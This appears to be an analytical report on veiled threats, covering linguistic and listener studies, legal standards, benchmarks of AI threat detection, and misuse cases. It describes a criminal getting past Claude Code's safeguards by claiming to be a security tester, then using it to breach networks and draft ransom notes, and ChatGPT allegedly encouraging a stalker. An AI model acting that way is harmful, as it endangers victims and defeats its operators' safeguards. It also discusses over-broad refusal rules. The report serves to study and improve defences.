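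| Christensen | 68 written | Published judgments of Danish higher courts | 75% |
| Tompkinson | 978 spoken | Recordings found online | 29% |

These percentages do not show how common veiled threats are, because the studies classified threats differently and drew them from different sources. Gales and Nini put conditional threats in their own category, while Tompkinson divided them between direct and indirect. An employer is more likely to send a threat to specialists if it is hard to interpret, while someone searching YouTube for threats will mostly find obvious ones. Tompkinson thinks the contrast between speech and writing may be partly real, since someone shouting has less time to plan a deniable message than someone writing a letter.

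### Swearing, conditions and the word "will"

The collections contradict several popular beliefs about how threats sound. When Gales surveyed people about threatening language, 73% named swearing as a feature, but it appeared in only 24% of the written threats in her collection and 37% of the spoken threats in Tompkinson's. Swearing also doesn't indicate how serious a spoken threat is, since it appeared in 33% of the threats to kill and 29% of the threats whose intended harm was unclear.

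Most threats don't come with a demand either, despite the belief that they do. About a quarter of the threats Muschalik studied set a condition, much as in Gales's collection. The highest figure, 37%, came from Nini's small sample. A system that looks only for "do this or else" would miss most threats.

There is some evidence for other features of threats. Nini found that threatening texts used "will", "shall", "I" and "you" more often than the other malicious texts in the study, and used fewer descriptive adjectives. This makes sense because a threat usually tells one person what another is going to do. Much ordinary correspondence does the same, so a firm letter from a landlord could easily share these features. Nini's texts as a whole, threatening or not, most resembled a category of writing and speech that includes professional letters and interviews.

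They are also less useful for veiled threats. In Tompkinson's recordings, threats to kill averaged about 0.9 words like "will" or "going to", and threats of an unclear harm about half as many. None of Nini's 67 features differed significantly between the direct, conditional and indirect threats, but the sample had only two direct threats, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Nini also left out texts shorter than 100 words, which excludes most text messages.

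These studies cannot measure how well wording identifies a veiled threat, because they don't compare real veiled threats with innocent messages that look like them, such as "I know where you live" from a courier. Gales's harmless texts and Nini's defamatory letters differ from threats in more obvious ways, and collections made up entirely of threats contain no innocent messages to compare.

### Listening for a threatening tone

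The custody officer could judge the man's voice as well as his words. Watt, Kelly and Llamas, in *Ratings of ‘threat’ and ‘intent’ by listeners exposed to neutrally-worded utterances*, tested how much a speaker's voice adds to such judgments. Eight British men read "I know where you live" aloud in an ordinary voice and then in a threatening one. They also read it as part of two short scripts, one harmless and one menacing, and the researchers extracted the sentence from those recordings. Speakers of Arabic, Swedish, Hebrew and Norwegian did the same in translation. Thirty English speakers who knew none of those languages then rated the recordings for threat and for intent to harm.

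The listeners could tell the threatening versions from the neutral ones, and did so more consistently in English. According to Tompkinson, listeners in the version of the study published in 2013 heard no difference in the foreign languages. Tone of voice seems to have little effect by itself, but it can matter a great deal when listeners understand the words and could take them either way.

Tompkinson then varied the voice. In one experiment, a single speaker recorded "I know where you live" and "I wouldn't do that if I were you" in a Cockney accent and in Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England. Software raised or lowered the pitch. Forty listeners rated the deeper versions and the Cockney versions as more threatening. They relied more on pitch and accent when judging "I wouldn't do that if I were you", which they found the less threatening sentence.

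The accent effect did not appear in a later study. Tompkinson, Mileva and Watt (2023), in *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues*, recorded twelve people saying that a bomb at York Station would go off that afternoon. Four spoke standard southern English, four were from Northern Ireland, and four had Arabic or Persian as their first language. Accent made no significant difference to the ratings. These speakers used their own accents, whereas the speaker in the earlier study performed both of his, perhaps with some exaggeration. With only four speakers per accent, differences between individual voices could have hidden a small effect, so the result does not show that listeners ignore accents.

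Listeners' beliefs about what they were hearing had a clearer effect. Tompkinson played 80 people who knew no German a German sentence about watching football highlights on television, spoken in five kinds of voice. He told half of them they were hearing bomb threats against a football stadium. That group gave higher threat ratings than the other group to every kind of voice except the harsh one, which both groups already found threatening.

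### Twelve listeners, one recording

The 2023 study also measured how much listeners agreed. Its 85 participants, nearly all of them young women at the University of York, rated recordings from 0 to 100 for how threatening they sounded. The researchers then drew random groups of 12, the size of an English jury, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in each group. The average gap ranged from 58 points for the recording that produced the most agreement to 77 for the one that produced the least. The disagreement remained after the researchers corrected for some people's tendency to rate everything high or low.

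These groups never talked to each other, whereas a real jury would hear evidence and discuss it. The participants were also students listening to what were in effect actors, and they had no reason to be afraid. The experiment doesn't show that juries are useless, but it makes it hard to argue that a threat is obvious to anyone who hears it.

Tompkinson and colleagues asked participants to rate how threatening each speaker sounded and, separately, how much intent to harm the speaker conveyed. Watt and colleagues had also asked for both ratings, because people can make empty threats, but they predicted that the two would be closely related. Tompkinson and colleagues found that the ratings rose and fell almost together. This matters for the intent standard because a juror who has to decide what a speaker intended may be judging how threatening he sounds.

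In a second experiment, the researchers showed 49 participants a stranger's face while they listened and told them it was the speaker's. Men's voices seemed more threatening to participants when the face looked dominant, even though the researchers asked only about the voice.

In *Investigating the phonetic and linguistic features used by speakers*, Kelly (2018) analyzed ten recordings of real direct threats, along with simulated threats by 41 volunteers, and found no compelling evidence that speakers share a threatening tone listeners could detect. Her speakers tended to become higher-pitched, louder and faster when they made threats. Listeners associate threats with deep voices, so they may be listening for the wrong thing. The University of York team found that some speakers instead lowered their pitch or volume.

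A defendant in Denmark, accused of threatening to cut a colleague's throat, raised this problem at his trial. He said he chose his words carefully because people heard his very deep voice and thought he was angry. The court convicted him and sentenced him to a fine and 30 days in prison. He may well have been guilty, but the experiments suggest that his complaint about deep voices was reasonable.

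A text message leaves out a lot, including the sender's tone of voice, which the reader has to imagine. These experiments suggest that people fill in what's missing with what they already believe about the sender. They don't show whether having to imagine the tone makes readers disagree more or less than listeners do.

### Whether the sender will carry it out

Someone who receives a threat usually wants to know whether the sender will act on it, but that does not determine whether the message is a threat. In March 2016, Seif Eldin Mustafa hijacked an EgyptAir flight by threatening to blow it up with an explosive belt. The belt contained no explosives, so he could not have carried out the threat, but it was still a threat and the people on board had good reason to believe it.

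Professional threat assessors have often treated "will" as a sign of commitment, and thought a sender who writes "I will" is more dangerous than one who writes "I might". Gales tested this by comparing threats in her collection that senders had carried out with threats they hadn't. "Will" and "shall" were more common in the threats that senders hadn't carried out. Adverbs expressing certainty, such as "definitely", were more common in the ones they had.

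The researchers and threat assessment professionals in her survey also had mistaken intuitions about softening language. They often associated it with threats that nobody would carry out, but the people who acted on their threats had often used it, either to shift responsibility to someone else or to leave room for negotiation.

A mild tone alone is not a reason to worry about a sender. Gales found differences in how often groups of messages used certain words, but she cautioned that no word corresponds neatly to what a sender goes on to do. Most of what matters for prediction, such as a history of violence or access to a weapon, isn't in the text.

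A chatbot can decline to draft a veiled threat without predicting violence, because the message can frighten its target even if no violence follows. Prediction matters more when a recipient shows the chatbot a message and asks, "Is he serious?" The chatbot can explain why the message sounds menacing, but it should say that it cannot tell from the wording whether she is in danger. Above all, it should not reassure her just because the sender was polite or seemed to leave himself a way out.

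### What linguists can tell a court

In 2015 the British Parliament's science office reported that jurors expect that language experts can detect lies and assess threat from a speaker's intonation, but the experts say they can do neither. The International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics tells members in its code of practice not to assess whether a speaker is sincere. *Who threatens who* (Bojsen-Møller, 2025) quotes the linguist Roger Shuy, who wrote that linguistics "cannot penetrate the inner motives and thoughts of the human mind". An expert who testified that a defendant meant to threaten someone would be claiming more than linguistics can establish.

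Linguists can still show which meanings the words allow and which of those fit the rest of the conversation. In the police cell case, a linguist could have explained that "do summat about it" doesn't specify an action, and that an aggressive tone is weak evidence of a plan to kill. Witnesses would still have been needed to establish whether the man had made an earlier threat.

This is a problem for the intent standard, because the research offers no easy way to determine what the speaker intended. The objective standard avoids that problem, but Gingiss thought that telling jurors to ask what a reasonable person would think doesn't define a threat or explain what such a person should base the decision on. Christensen's conditions partly address his objection, since a juror can ask whether the message refers to a future act, whether the sender seemed able to carry it out, and whether the target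 would have dreaded it.

Danish courts apply a largely objective test. They ask whether a threat was "fit" to cause serious fear, although prosecutors must also prove intent. Bojsen-Møller examined 50 judgments and found that just over half never mentioned how the victim had reacted. In others, the victims had gone into hiding or slept with a knife beside the bed. In one case, the defendant told a third person that he would shoot someone, and the court treated this as a threat because the victim would probably hear about it.

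The test seems workable, since only two of the 50 cases ended in acquittal, but that doesn't prove the judges were right. A court can sometimes check a finding about intent against a diary or a confession, but there is no such record of what a reasonable person would have thought. The closest we can come to checking is to see whether sensible people with the same information agree, and they disagreed about the York recordings.

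Anyone using an objective test should therefore ask more than one reader, and give them the context first. An AI company that collects human judgments to train or test a system could show each message to a dozen people, tell them what the recipient knew, and record how many find it threatening. If four of the twelve do, a court might well decide that a reasonable person would not. A drafting tool that looks for a substantial risk could still warn the user on the basis of those four.

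## How well AI models recognize veiled threats

The most direct published test of whether AI models recognize veiled threats uses ThreatCore, a dataset of 21,764 English messages that Bruni and colleagues released in May 2026. The test measures whether a system can sort finished messages into threats and non-threats, and it relied on two readers who knew nothing about the recipients. There is much less evidence on whether a chatbot notices that a user is asking it to write a veiled threat.

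### What ThreatCore counts as a threat

Bruni and colleagues define a threat as a statement meant to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to intimidate or control the target. ThreatCore divides statements into explicit threats (roughly, direct ones), implicit threats (roughly, veiled ones) and non-threats.

This definition refers to what the sender meant, as the intent standard does, but the annotators had only the text, so they judged how a reader would understand the words. ThreatCore therefore tests something close to the objective standard, without the context that a court would consider.

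Some of the statements that ThreatCore labels as threats might also not be threats in law. "He needs to be tortured" counts as a threat, although Judge Kozinski thought a threat had to convey that the writer or his associates would carry it out, and this writer never suggests that. "Lock her up!" does not count, although it calls for punishment. ThreatCore seems to treat calls for violence as threats but not calls for prison, which makes sense for content moderation.

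### Earlier "threats" that turned out to be something else

To build the dataset, Bruni and colleagues gathered messages labeled as threats or violence in seven earlier datasets. A PhD candidate and a master's student then independently relabeled each message, following written guidelines. The resulting dataset contains 15,691 messages, of which 55.86% are not threats, 39.07% are explicit threats and 5.07%, or about 800, are implicit threats.

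More than half of the non-threats came from one category. An earlier collection of Telegram replies included 4,658 messages labeled "judicial threats", many of them slogans about jailing politicians, and the annotators rejected 4,510 of those labels. Without this category, the share of non-threats would be a little under 40%. The two teams disagreed about whether a demand for prosecution is a threat, so the rejected labels were not necessarily all mistakes.

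In Latent Hatred, a dataset of hateful tweets, the annotators rejected 453 of 666 messages labeled as threatening. A classifier trained on such labels would learn partly to detect hostility.

Eight hundred implicit threats were too few for a reliable test, so the team added 6,073 synthetic messages, using Grok-3 to write the veiled ones. The annotators checked these too and labeled 532 of them non-threats. The additions raised the share of implicit threats from 5% to about 23%, and about five-sixths of the implicit threats in the final dataset are synthetic.

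### Why the two annotators agreed

The two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 on the collected messages and 0.964 on the synthetic ones. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of messages on which the annotators agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance.

If both annotators used the three labels in roughly the final proportions, they would have agreed by chance on about 47% of the collected messages. A kappa of 0.91 then means they agreed on about 95%. They disagreed on the other 5%, nearly 800 messages, which is about the number of implicit threats. The annotators could therefore have disagreed often about veiled threats and still reached this kappa, because most of the other messages were easier.

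Small groups of listeners in the York experiments gave the same recording very different ratings, which seems to conflict with this result. But those listeners had no guidelines and used a scale from 0 to 100. Two people who rate a message 55 and 95 might both say yes if asked whether it is a threat. ThreatCore's synthetic examples were also easier to agree on, because a model had written nearly all of them to be threats.

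Both findings can therefore be right. The annotators' agreement shows that two people can apply the same guidelines consistently, but ordinary readers might still draw the line elsewhere.

### How the models did

Bruni and colleagues tested eight systems on the three labels. The table shows each system's precision on implicit threats (the share of messages it labeled implicit threats that were in fact implicit threats) and its recall (the share of implicit threats it labeled correctly). The last column shows the share of harmless messages that it did not label as threats.

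| System | Precision, implicit threats | Recall, implicit threats | Recall, non-threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.283 | 0.005 | 0.993 |
| ModernBERT | 0.328 | 0.901 | 0.092 |
| GPT-oss:20b | 0.632 | 0.777 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.482 | 0.839 | 0.562 |
| Grok-3 | 0.672 | 0.607 | 0.833 |
| Phi4:14b | 0.337 | 0.456 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5:7b | 0.513 | 0.741 | 0.476 |
| Llama3.3:70b | 0.364 | 0.891 | 0.322 |

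Perspective, an automated tool that scores text for abusive language, detected about one in 200 implicit threats and missed more than three-quarters of the explicit ones. The researchers counted a message as flagged only if its threat score reached 0.7, a cutoff used in earlier studies. A lower cutoff would have caught more threats but also flagged more harmless messages.

ModernBERT, a small general-purpose text classifier, found 90% of the implicit threats, but it also labeled more than 90% of the harmless messages as threats, so its high recall doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. Llama3.3:70b had the same problem to a lesser degree, labeling about two thirds of the harmless messages as threats.

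GPT-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, had the best overall balance but still mistook about a third of the harmless messages for threats. Grok-3 was more cautious about labeling messages as threats and missed more of them. It mislabeled 39% of the implicit threats, even though it had written most of them. A model that can write a veiled threat on request may therefore fail to recognize one later.

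These scores slightly understate how well the systems would perform in use. If a model labels an implicit threat as explicit, ThreatCore counts that as an error, but a chatbot deciding whether to question a request would have detected the threat either way.

Many false alarms involved angry political speech. Models labeled "lock her up!!" and "All the FBI should be put in prison" as threats. Similarly, Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, a study of film dialogue, found that older models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, tended to mistake foul language and general toxicity for manipulation. Smaller models were especially prone to this.

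### Asking who will do what to whom

Bruni and colleagues improved some of the results by first having a model identify the actor who would cause the harm, the action and the victim, and then giving those answers to the classifier along with the message. For "I know where you live", the actor would be the sender and the victim the recipient. The message doesn't state the action, so the model has to work out what the sender might be implying.

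The next table shows the effect on F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either one is low.

| Model | F1 on implicit threats, before | After | Recall on non-threats, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4:14b | 0.375 | 0.749 | 0.858 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5:7b | 0.607 | 0.713 | 0.476 | 0.575 |
| Llama3.3:70b | 0.517 | 0.585 | 0.322 | 0.629 |
| GPT-oss:20b | 0.697 | 0.664 | 0.658 | 0.683 |

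Phi4, a small model from Microsoft, doubled its score and became the best system in the study, although it mistook slightly more harmless messages for threats. Llama improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. GPT-oss got slightly worse on implicit threats because it labeled too few messages as threats, and its recall fell from 0.777 to 0.605. Even with the extra step, models still treated a call to "arrest and remove" someone as a threat.

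Research on indirect language in general has produced similarly mixed results. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested prompts based on linguists' theories of how listeners infer what a speaker means. With a prompt based on one theory, a small model's score on indirect speech rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and another's fell from 0.78 to 0.77. A developer would have to test such a prompt on its own model before relying on it.

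The team could not test the extra step on GPT-4o-mini or Grok-3 because it accessed both through Microsoft's Azure service, whose safety filters blocked the models from naming the violent action. Filters meant to prevent harmful text can therefore make it harder for a model to recognize a threat, since the model sometimes has to spell out the implied harm first.

### What ThreatCore cannot show

All of these models were much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. The team left out larger open models because its hardware couldn't run them. The scores are good evidence that small and older models had trouble recognizing veiled threats, but a current model could do much better.

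The synthetic examples also limit the results because Grok-3 may repeat certain phrasings, and a system could score well by learning to recognize its style. Real senders write for one person, often after months of contact, so their messages may look quite different.

The dataset's biggest weakness for studying veiled threats is that it presents each message without context. A dataset like this can include only veiled threats that readers can recognize from the text alone, which are probably the easier ones.

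Researchers on hate speech have the same problem. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that most tests give the system no context, and tries having a language model supply background information about each post. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) separates context-dependent hate from other implicit kinds and argues that most detectors wrongly treat them all the same way. General background could help a system understand a slogan or a news reference, but it would not reveal that a recipient had blocked the sender, which only the people involved know.

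### Coded language in requests

A chatbot that drafts messages also has to notice harm in a request. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with dogwhistles, terms that seem neutral to most people but have a hateful meaning for a particular audience. Its benchmark, DogBench, puts 223 such terms into 50 prompt templates, making 11,150 prompts. One template asks the model how it would join an online discussion of the term. For comparison, the researchers put openly offensive terms into the same templates.

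Ten models answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each answer was harmful. People who checked 500 of these judgments agreed with 92.6% of them. On average, the models produced harmful text for 16.70% of the coded prompts and 3.83% of the openly offensive ones. Every model, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on the coded prompts.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 19.75% of the coded prompts, compared with 16.78% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may understand the hidden meaning better without having learned to refuse it. If so, making a drafting tool safer would require training it to refuse veiled threats as well as recognize them.

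The fourfold gap partly reflects how the researchers scored the answers. For coded prompts, an innocent-looking answer counted as harmful if it endorsed the term's hidden meaning. For openly offensive prompts, only explicitly harmful text counted. A model that didn't recognize a coded term could therefore fail by unknowingly endorsing its hidden meaning. DogBench shows that coded requests produce more text that someone could read as hateful, but it can't distinguish models that missed the hidden meaning from models that understood it and complied.

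Models also often miss hate expressed through metaphor. *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and found that the best one identified only 54.6% of hateful statements expressed as metaphors, while every model identified more than 71% of openly hateful ones.

Dogwhistles and hateful metaphors usually target groups, and their hidden meanings are widely known within some community. A veiled threat, however, may depend on something only two people know. Results on coded hate give reason to doubt that models recognize veiled threats well, but they can't be used to estimate how often models fail.

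### Tests of more recent models

Newer tests cover harassment and violence more broadly. *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) tested 14 models with prompts based on government regulations and company policies. A model scored 1 for refusing, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer, and 0 for complying. On harassment requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.96, Mistral Large scored 0.14, and ten others scored between 0.48 and 0.60.

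GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1 because filters on the companies' services blocked every prompt in the benchmark before it reached the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how often those filters also block harmless requests, so filters with a perfect score could still be blocking many of them.

The prompts also make the user's harmful purpose as clear as possible, whereas a user who wants a veiled threat may give no purpose at all. The prompts follow an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which was meant to let human readers recognize the risky intention. The scoring is also a poor fit for borderline messages, because a chatbot that asks who the message is for would probably get half marks.

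Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), the model avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's own chat site, it avoided helping with 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

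These are very good results, but the requests in both sets were meant to be clear cases, and the overall rates don't show how the model handles threatening messages. On the version without instructions, the model did worse than Claude Opus 5, and requests about targeted violence accounted for a small part of the gap. Anthropic also found that in longer conversations the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, which would be a serious weakness in a drafting tool.

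Other recent work is about different dangers. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes veiled menace in its definition of a threat, but the threats it describes are ones a model makes against its user. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the Elevate benchmark, which tested whether 11 chatbots help radicalize people with grievances.

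*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training models that screen chatbot conversations, has a threat category that includes intimidation and knowingly putting someone in fear of injury. But the category also bars the chatbot from discussing any communication of intent to inflict "harm or loss" on someone. Read literally, that covers a creditor's warning that he will sue, and even a frightened person's question about what a message means. A category like this needs testing on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

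### The test that is missing

No published test appears to measure how chatbots respond to requests to draft veiled threats. Researchers could build one by keeping the requested message the same and changing the facts around it. For example, a user could ask for a text telling a coworker, "I'll be in the parking lot when you finish." In one version, the two share a ride home. In another, the coworker has just reported the user to their manager. In a third, the user says he wants the coworker to be nervous. A model that reacts only to the wording would treat all three requests the same.

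The test would also need many lawful requests that resemble threats, such as requests for demand letters or a villain's dialogue. Some conversations should continue after the model's first reply, so that the user can explain the request, insist on the wording or change their story.

Each request would need three human judgments, one for each legal standard. A panel of informed readers, like the dozen suggested earlier, could make the judgment for the objective standard. Other readers, who see the whole conversation, could judge whether the user had noticed the risk and whether he meant to threaten anyone. Comparing a model's behavior with these judgments would show which standard it follows in practice, which may differ from its published policy.

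DogBench could not distinguish a model that fails to recognize a threat from one that recognizes it and helps anyway. Researchers should measure recognition separately, which they could do by asking the model in a fresh conversation how the recipient would probably take the message. If the model calls the message frightening but wrote it when asked, the developer needs to change how the model responds to risk. If the model identifies no problem, the developer has to improve recognition first.

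Graders would have to read what the model wrote, because counting refusals is not enough. Asking a sensible question or offering a plain version of the message should earn full credit. A rewrite that sounds more polite but still hints at harm should count as a failure. Researchers should also run the test with the company's filters on and off to find out whether the model or a filter produced the result.

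A small test would not distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. If a model handles 90% of 100 requests correctly, the margin of error is about six percentage points. With 400 requests, it falls to about three. The lawful and threatening requests each need a sample of that size, because a model can do well on one group and badly on the other.

Humans should write the test requests, since a tested model could have an advantage on examples it wrote itself. The researchers could publish the scores and a sample of the requests but keep the models' answers private, because a public collection of veiled threats that got past a chatbot would help people who want to make such threats.

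## What it costs to help a threat and to block lawful speech

Whoever sets the rules for a drafting tool has to decide how many lawful messages it may refuse in order to stop one threat. That depends partly on how much the tool contributes to the harm, since a refusal does little to stop a stalker who would have sent the same words anyway.

### Encouraging a stalker

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, stalked 11 women in five states during 2025. He turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations online, and talked about them on his podcast. He pleaded guilty to 11 federal counts in March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported that a judge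 sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison.

Some of his threats were direct, such as a promise to break a woman's jaw, and others were veiled. He spoke of his victims facing "judgment day", and when one woman told him she felt physically threatened, he asked whether people wanted to see a dead body.

Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". The indictment, quoted in Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*, alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to continue the podcast because "haters" would bring in money. He also said it told him to keep messaging women and to look for a wife in places such as athletic communities. Much of this rests on Dadig's own account, which he had reasons to embellish.

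He could have threatened people without ChatGPT. Several Pittsburgh gyms had banned him for harassing women by the summer of 2024, and he delivered the threats on his podcast in his own voice. The allegations are that ChatGPT encouraged him, which may have prolonged the stalking, though nobody can say by how much. A rule against drafting threats would not have helped his victims, but a chatbot might have helped them if it had detected how many women had told him to leave them alone and stopped advising him to contact more.

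### Ransom notes for 17 organizations

AI contributed far more to a series of extortion attempts that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks and steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, in about a month. He then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how Claude studied the stolen financial records to decide how much each victim could pay, then wrote the ransom notes. The notes cited the victim's finances and number of employees, named regulations the victim might have broken, and gave two or three days to respond. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The notes appeared on the victims' screens when their computers started up.

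These threats were conditional and explicit. The criminal did not need AI for the basic message, since anyone can write "pay or we publish". He would have found it much harder to break into so many networks alone and read enough of the stolen files to learn what each victim feared most. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team.

The criminal had told Claude that he was an authorized security tester, but by the time Claude was writing ransom notes, nobody could reasonably have taken the job for a security test.

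Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone causes with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One group in the report stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Here too, the stolen data frightened the victim more than the wording of a threat could have.

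### Fake reports, fake images and a fake obituary

Uplift is harder to measure in harassment by individuals. A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-style reports portraying her as mentally ill and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. In her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she argues that he could not otherwise have produced such documents at that "volume and speed". Her claim is plausible, since few people can imitate a psychologist at length, but it remains an allegation.

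James Florence of Massachusetts programmed chatbots to converse with strangers online and used AI to make pornographic images of the women he was harassing, according to the Department of Justice's *Plymouth man agrees to plead guilty*. He was sentenced to nine years in prison. His campaign lasted 16 years, according to the department's *Serial cyberstalker who terrorized women* (2025), so he spent most of it without modern AI, which later gave him more convincing material.

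In a Michigan case, Joshua Stilman used AI to make fake nude images of a woman from her public photographs, then threatened to release them to her nearly 100,000 followers unless she kept answering his messages, according to the Department of Justice's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty*. He would have had no such images to release without an image generator or some skill at editing photographs.

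Governments also intimidate people, and at least one operation has continued after a chatbot refused to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT declined, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

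The user's other reports described attempts to frighten Chinese dissidents abroad. Operators had posted a fake obituary for one of them, Jie Lijian, along with pictures of a gravestone. They had also posed as US immigration officials to warn another dissident that their public statements were illegal. OpenAI could not confirm every claim, but Voice of America had reported on the false news of Jie's death in 2023. An obituary for a living man is a clear veiled threat, even though it doesn't mention any intended harm.

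Across these cases AI supplied encouragement, access to data, or material to threaten people with. A veiled threat needs only a few words, and most people who want to frighten a former partner can find them without help. This suggests that AI usually adds little by drafting a single text. It could help more if the sender writes the recipient's language badly, has many targets, or wants an open threat reworded until it sounds innocent. There may also be more AI-drafted threats than the public record shows, because the recipient of a one-line text cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and investigators find out only if they see the sender's chat logs.

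### What a frightening message does to its target

One of Dadig's victims moved house, lost sleep and cut her working hours because she feared he would appear at her job. Research suggests that this is typical of serious stalking cases. In *The impact of stalkers on their victims* (1997), the psychiatrists Michele Pathé and Paul Mullen surveyed 100 Australian victims. Ninety-four had made major changes to their social or working lives, 53 had cut back or given up work or study, and 39 had moved home.

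Thirty-seven of the stalking victims met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Another 18 had its symptoms but did not qualify, because the diagnosis required actual or threatened physical harm and their stalkers had neither harmed them nor threatened to. Fear this severe evidently doesn't require an explicit threat. The sample leaned toward severe cases, since many of the victims had sought help. They had also been pursued for months or years, so one ambiguous text from a stranger would cause much less fear.

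Witnesses can be afraid even when nobody has threatened them. Robert Davis, Barbara Smith and Madeline Henley interviewed victims and witnesses in New York for *Victim/Witness Intimidation in the Bronx Courts* (1990). About 36% said that someone had threatened them directly. Of the rest, 57% still feared reprisals. A mild reminder, such as a greeting from the defendant's cousin outside her building, may be enough to keep such a witness from testifying. The case may then collapse, which harms other people too.

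Judges have received threats with no words in them. In 2020 a gunman dressed as a delivery driver murdered Daniel Anderl, the son of Judge Esther Salas, at the family's home in New Jersey. In 2025, people anonymously sent pizzas to the homes of judges around the United States, some in Daniel Anderl's name. Salas and other judges took the deliveries to mean that the senders knew where the judges and their children lived. A text classifier without information about the murder would not flag a pizza order, even one placed in Daniel Anderl's name.

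Threats also affect who is willing to hold office. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, surveyed more than 1,700 officeholders for *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* (2024). More than 40% of state legislators said they had received threats in the previous three years, and around four in ten local officeholders said abuse had made them less willing to run again or seek higher office. People with the worst experiences may be more likely to answer such surveys, and their answers about running again may not predict what they do.

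None of this research isolates the effect of veiled wording. The stalking victims had also endured phone calls and unwanted visits, and the Brennan Center asked about many kinds of abuse. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that intimidation can badly damage someone's life without an explicit threat. A chatbot that declined to write one message would probably prevent only a small part of that damage.

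### Lawful messages that sound like threats

Some lawful letters have to announce an unpleasant consequence. In England and Wales, the courts expect someone with a claim to write to the other side before suing, explain what they want and allow a reasonable time for a reply, usually 14 days in a simple case. A claimant who skips this step can have to pay extra legal costs. A tool that refused any request combining a demand, a deadline and a consequence would refuse to write this letter.

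Complaints about wages and housing are often angrier, because the writer may be about to lose a home or a month's pay. "You have until Friday and then I'm going to the authorities" is an ordinary thing for an unpaid cleaner to write, but it is close to a legal boundary. The *Model Penal Code* treats taking money by threatening to accuse someone of a crime as theft, though it allows a defense for people who honestly claim the money as compensation for the wrong they are complaining about. An AI tool could help the cleaner ask for her wages and mention the labor department separately. If it refuses, she may send a worse letter or give up the claim.

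Slang and protest slogans, such as the "86 47" in James Comey's seashells, cause trouble because their meaning depends on who is using them.

A joke can lead to a conviction even when its target doesn't take it as a serious threat. In January 2010, after snow closed his local airport, an English accountant named Paul Chambers posted on Twitter that the airport had a little over a week to sort itself out or he would blow it "sky high". An airport manager found the post days later, and the airport did not consider it a credible threat. The police arrested Chambers anyway. A court convicted him of sending a menacing message, he lost his job, and the High Court did not overturn the conviction until July 2012.

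Religious language is often vengeful. In 2016 Senator David Perdue of Georgia urged an audience of Christian conservatives to pray for President Obama in the words of Psalm 109, "Let his days be few". The audience laughed, and his office said he meant Obama's days as president. The next verse asks that the man's children be fatherless and his wife a widow. Someone who knows the psalm could find the remark sinister, while someone who doesn't might hear only impatience for the next election. A preacher who asks a chatbot for help with a sermon on the same psalm deserves an answer, and so does a crime writer whose villain has to frighten a witness without saying anything incriminating.

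### The same lyrics under two labels

Readers' assumptions can strongly affect how they interpret lyrics. Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich tested this in *The threatening nature of "rap" music* (2016). In their first experiment, all participants read the same violent lyrics from a 1960 song by the folk group the Kingston Trio about a man who shoots a deputy. The researchers told some participants that the lyrics were from a rap song and others that they were from a country song.

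Participants who thought they were reading rap found the words more offensive, more literal and more in need of regulation. The second experiment used different lyrics and produced the same pattern. In the third, the researchers also varied the race of the supposed songwriter, which made no detectable difference. The genre label alone changed the ratings, but racial stereotypes could still play a part, because people may associate rap with Black performers whatever they are told about one songwriter.

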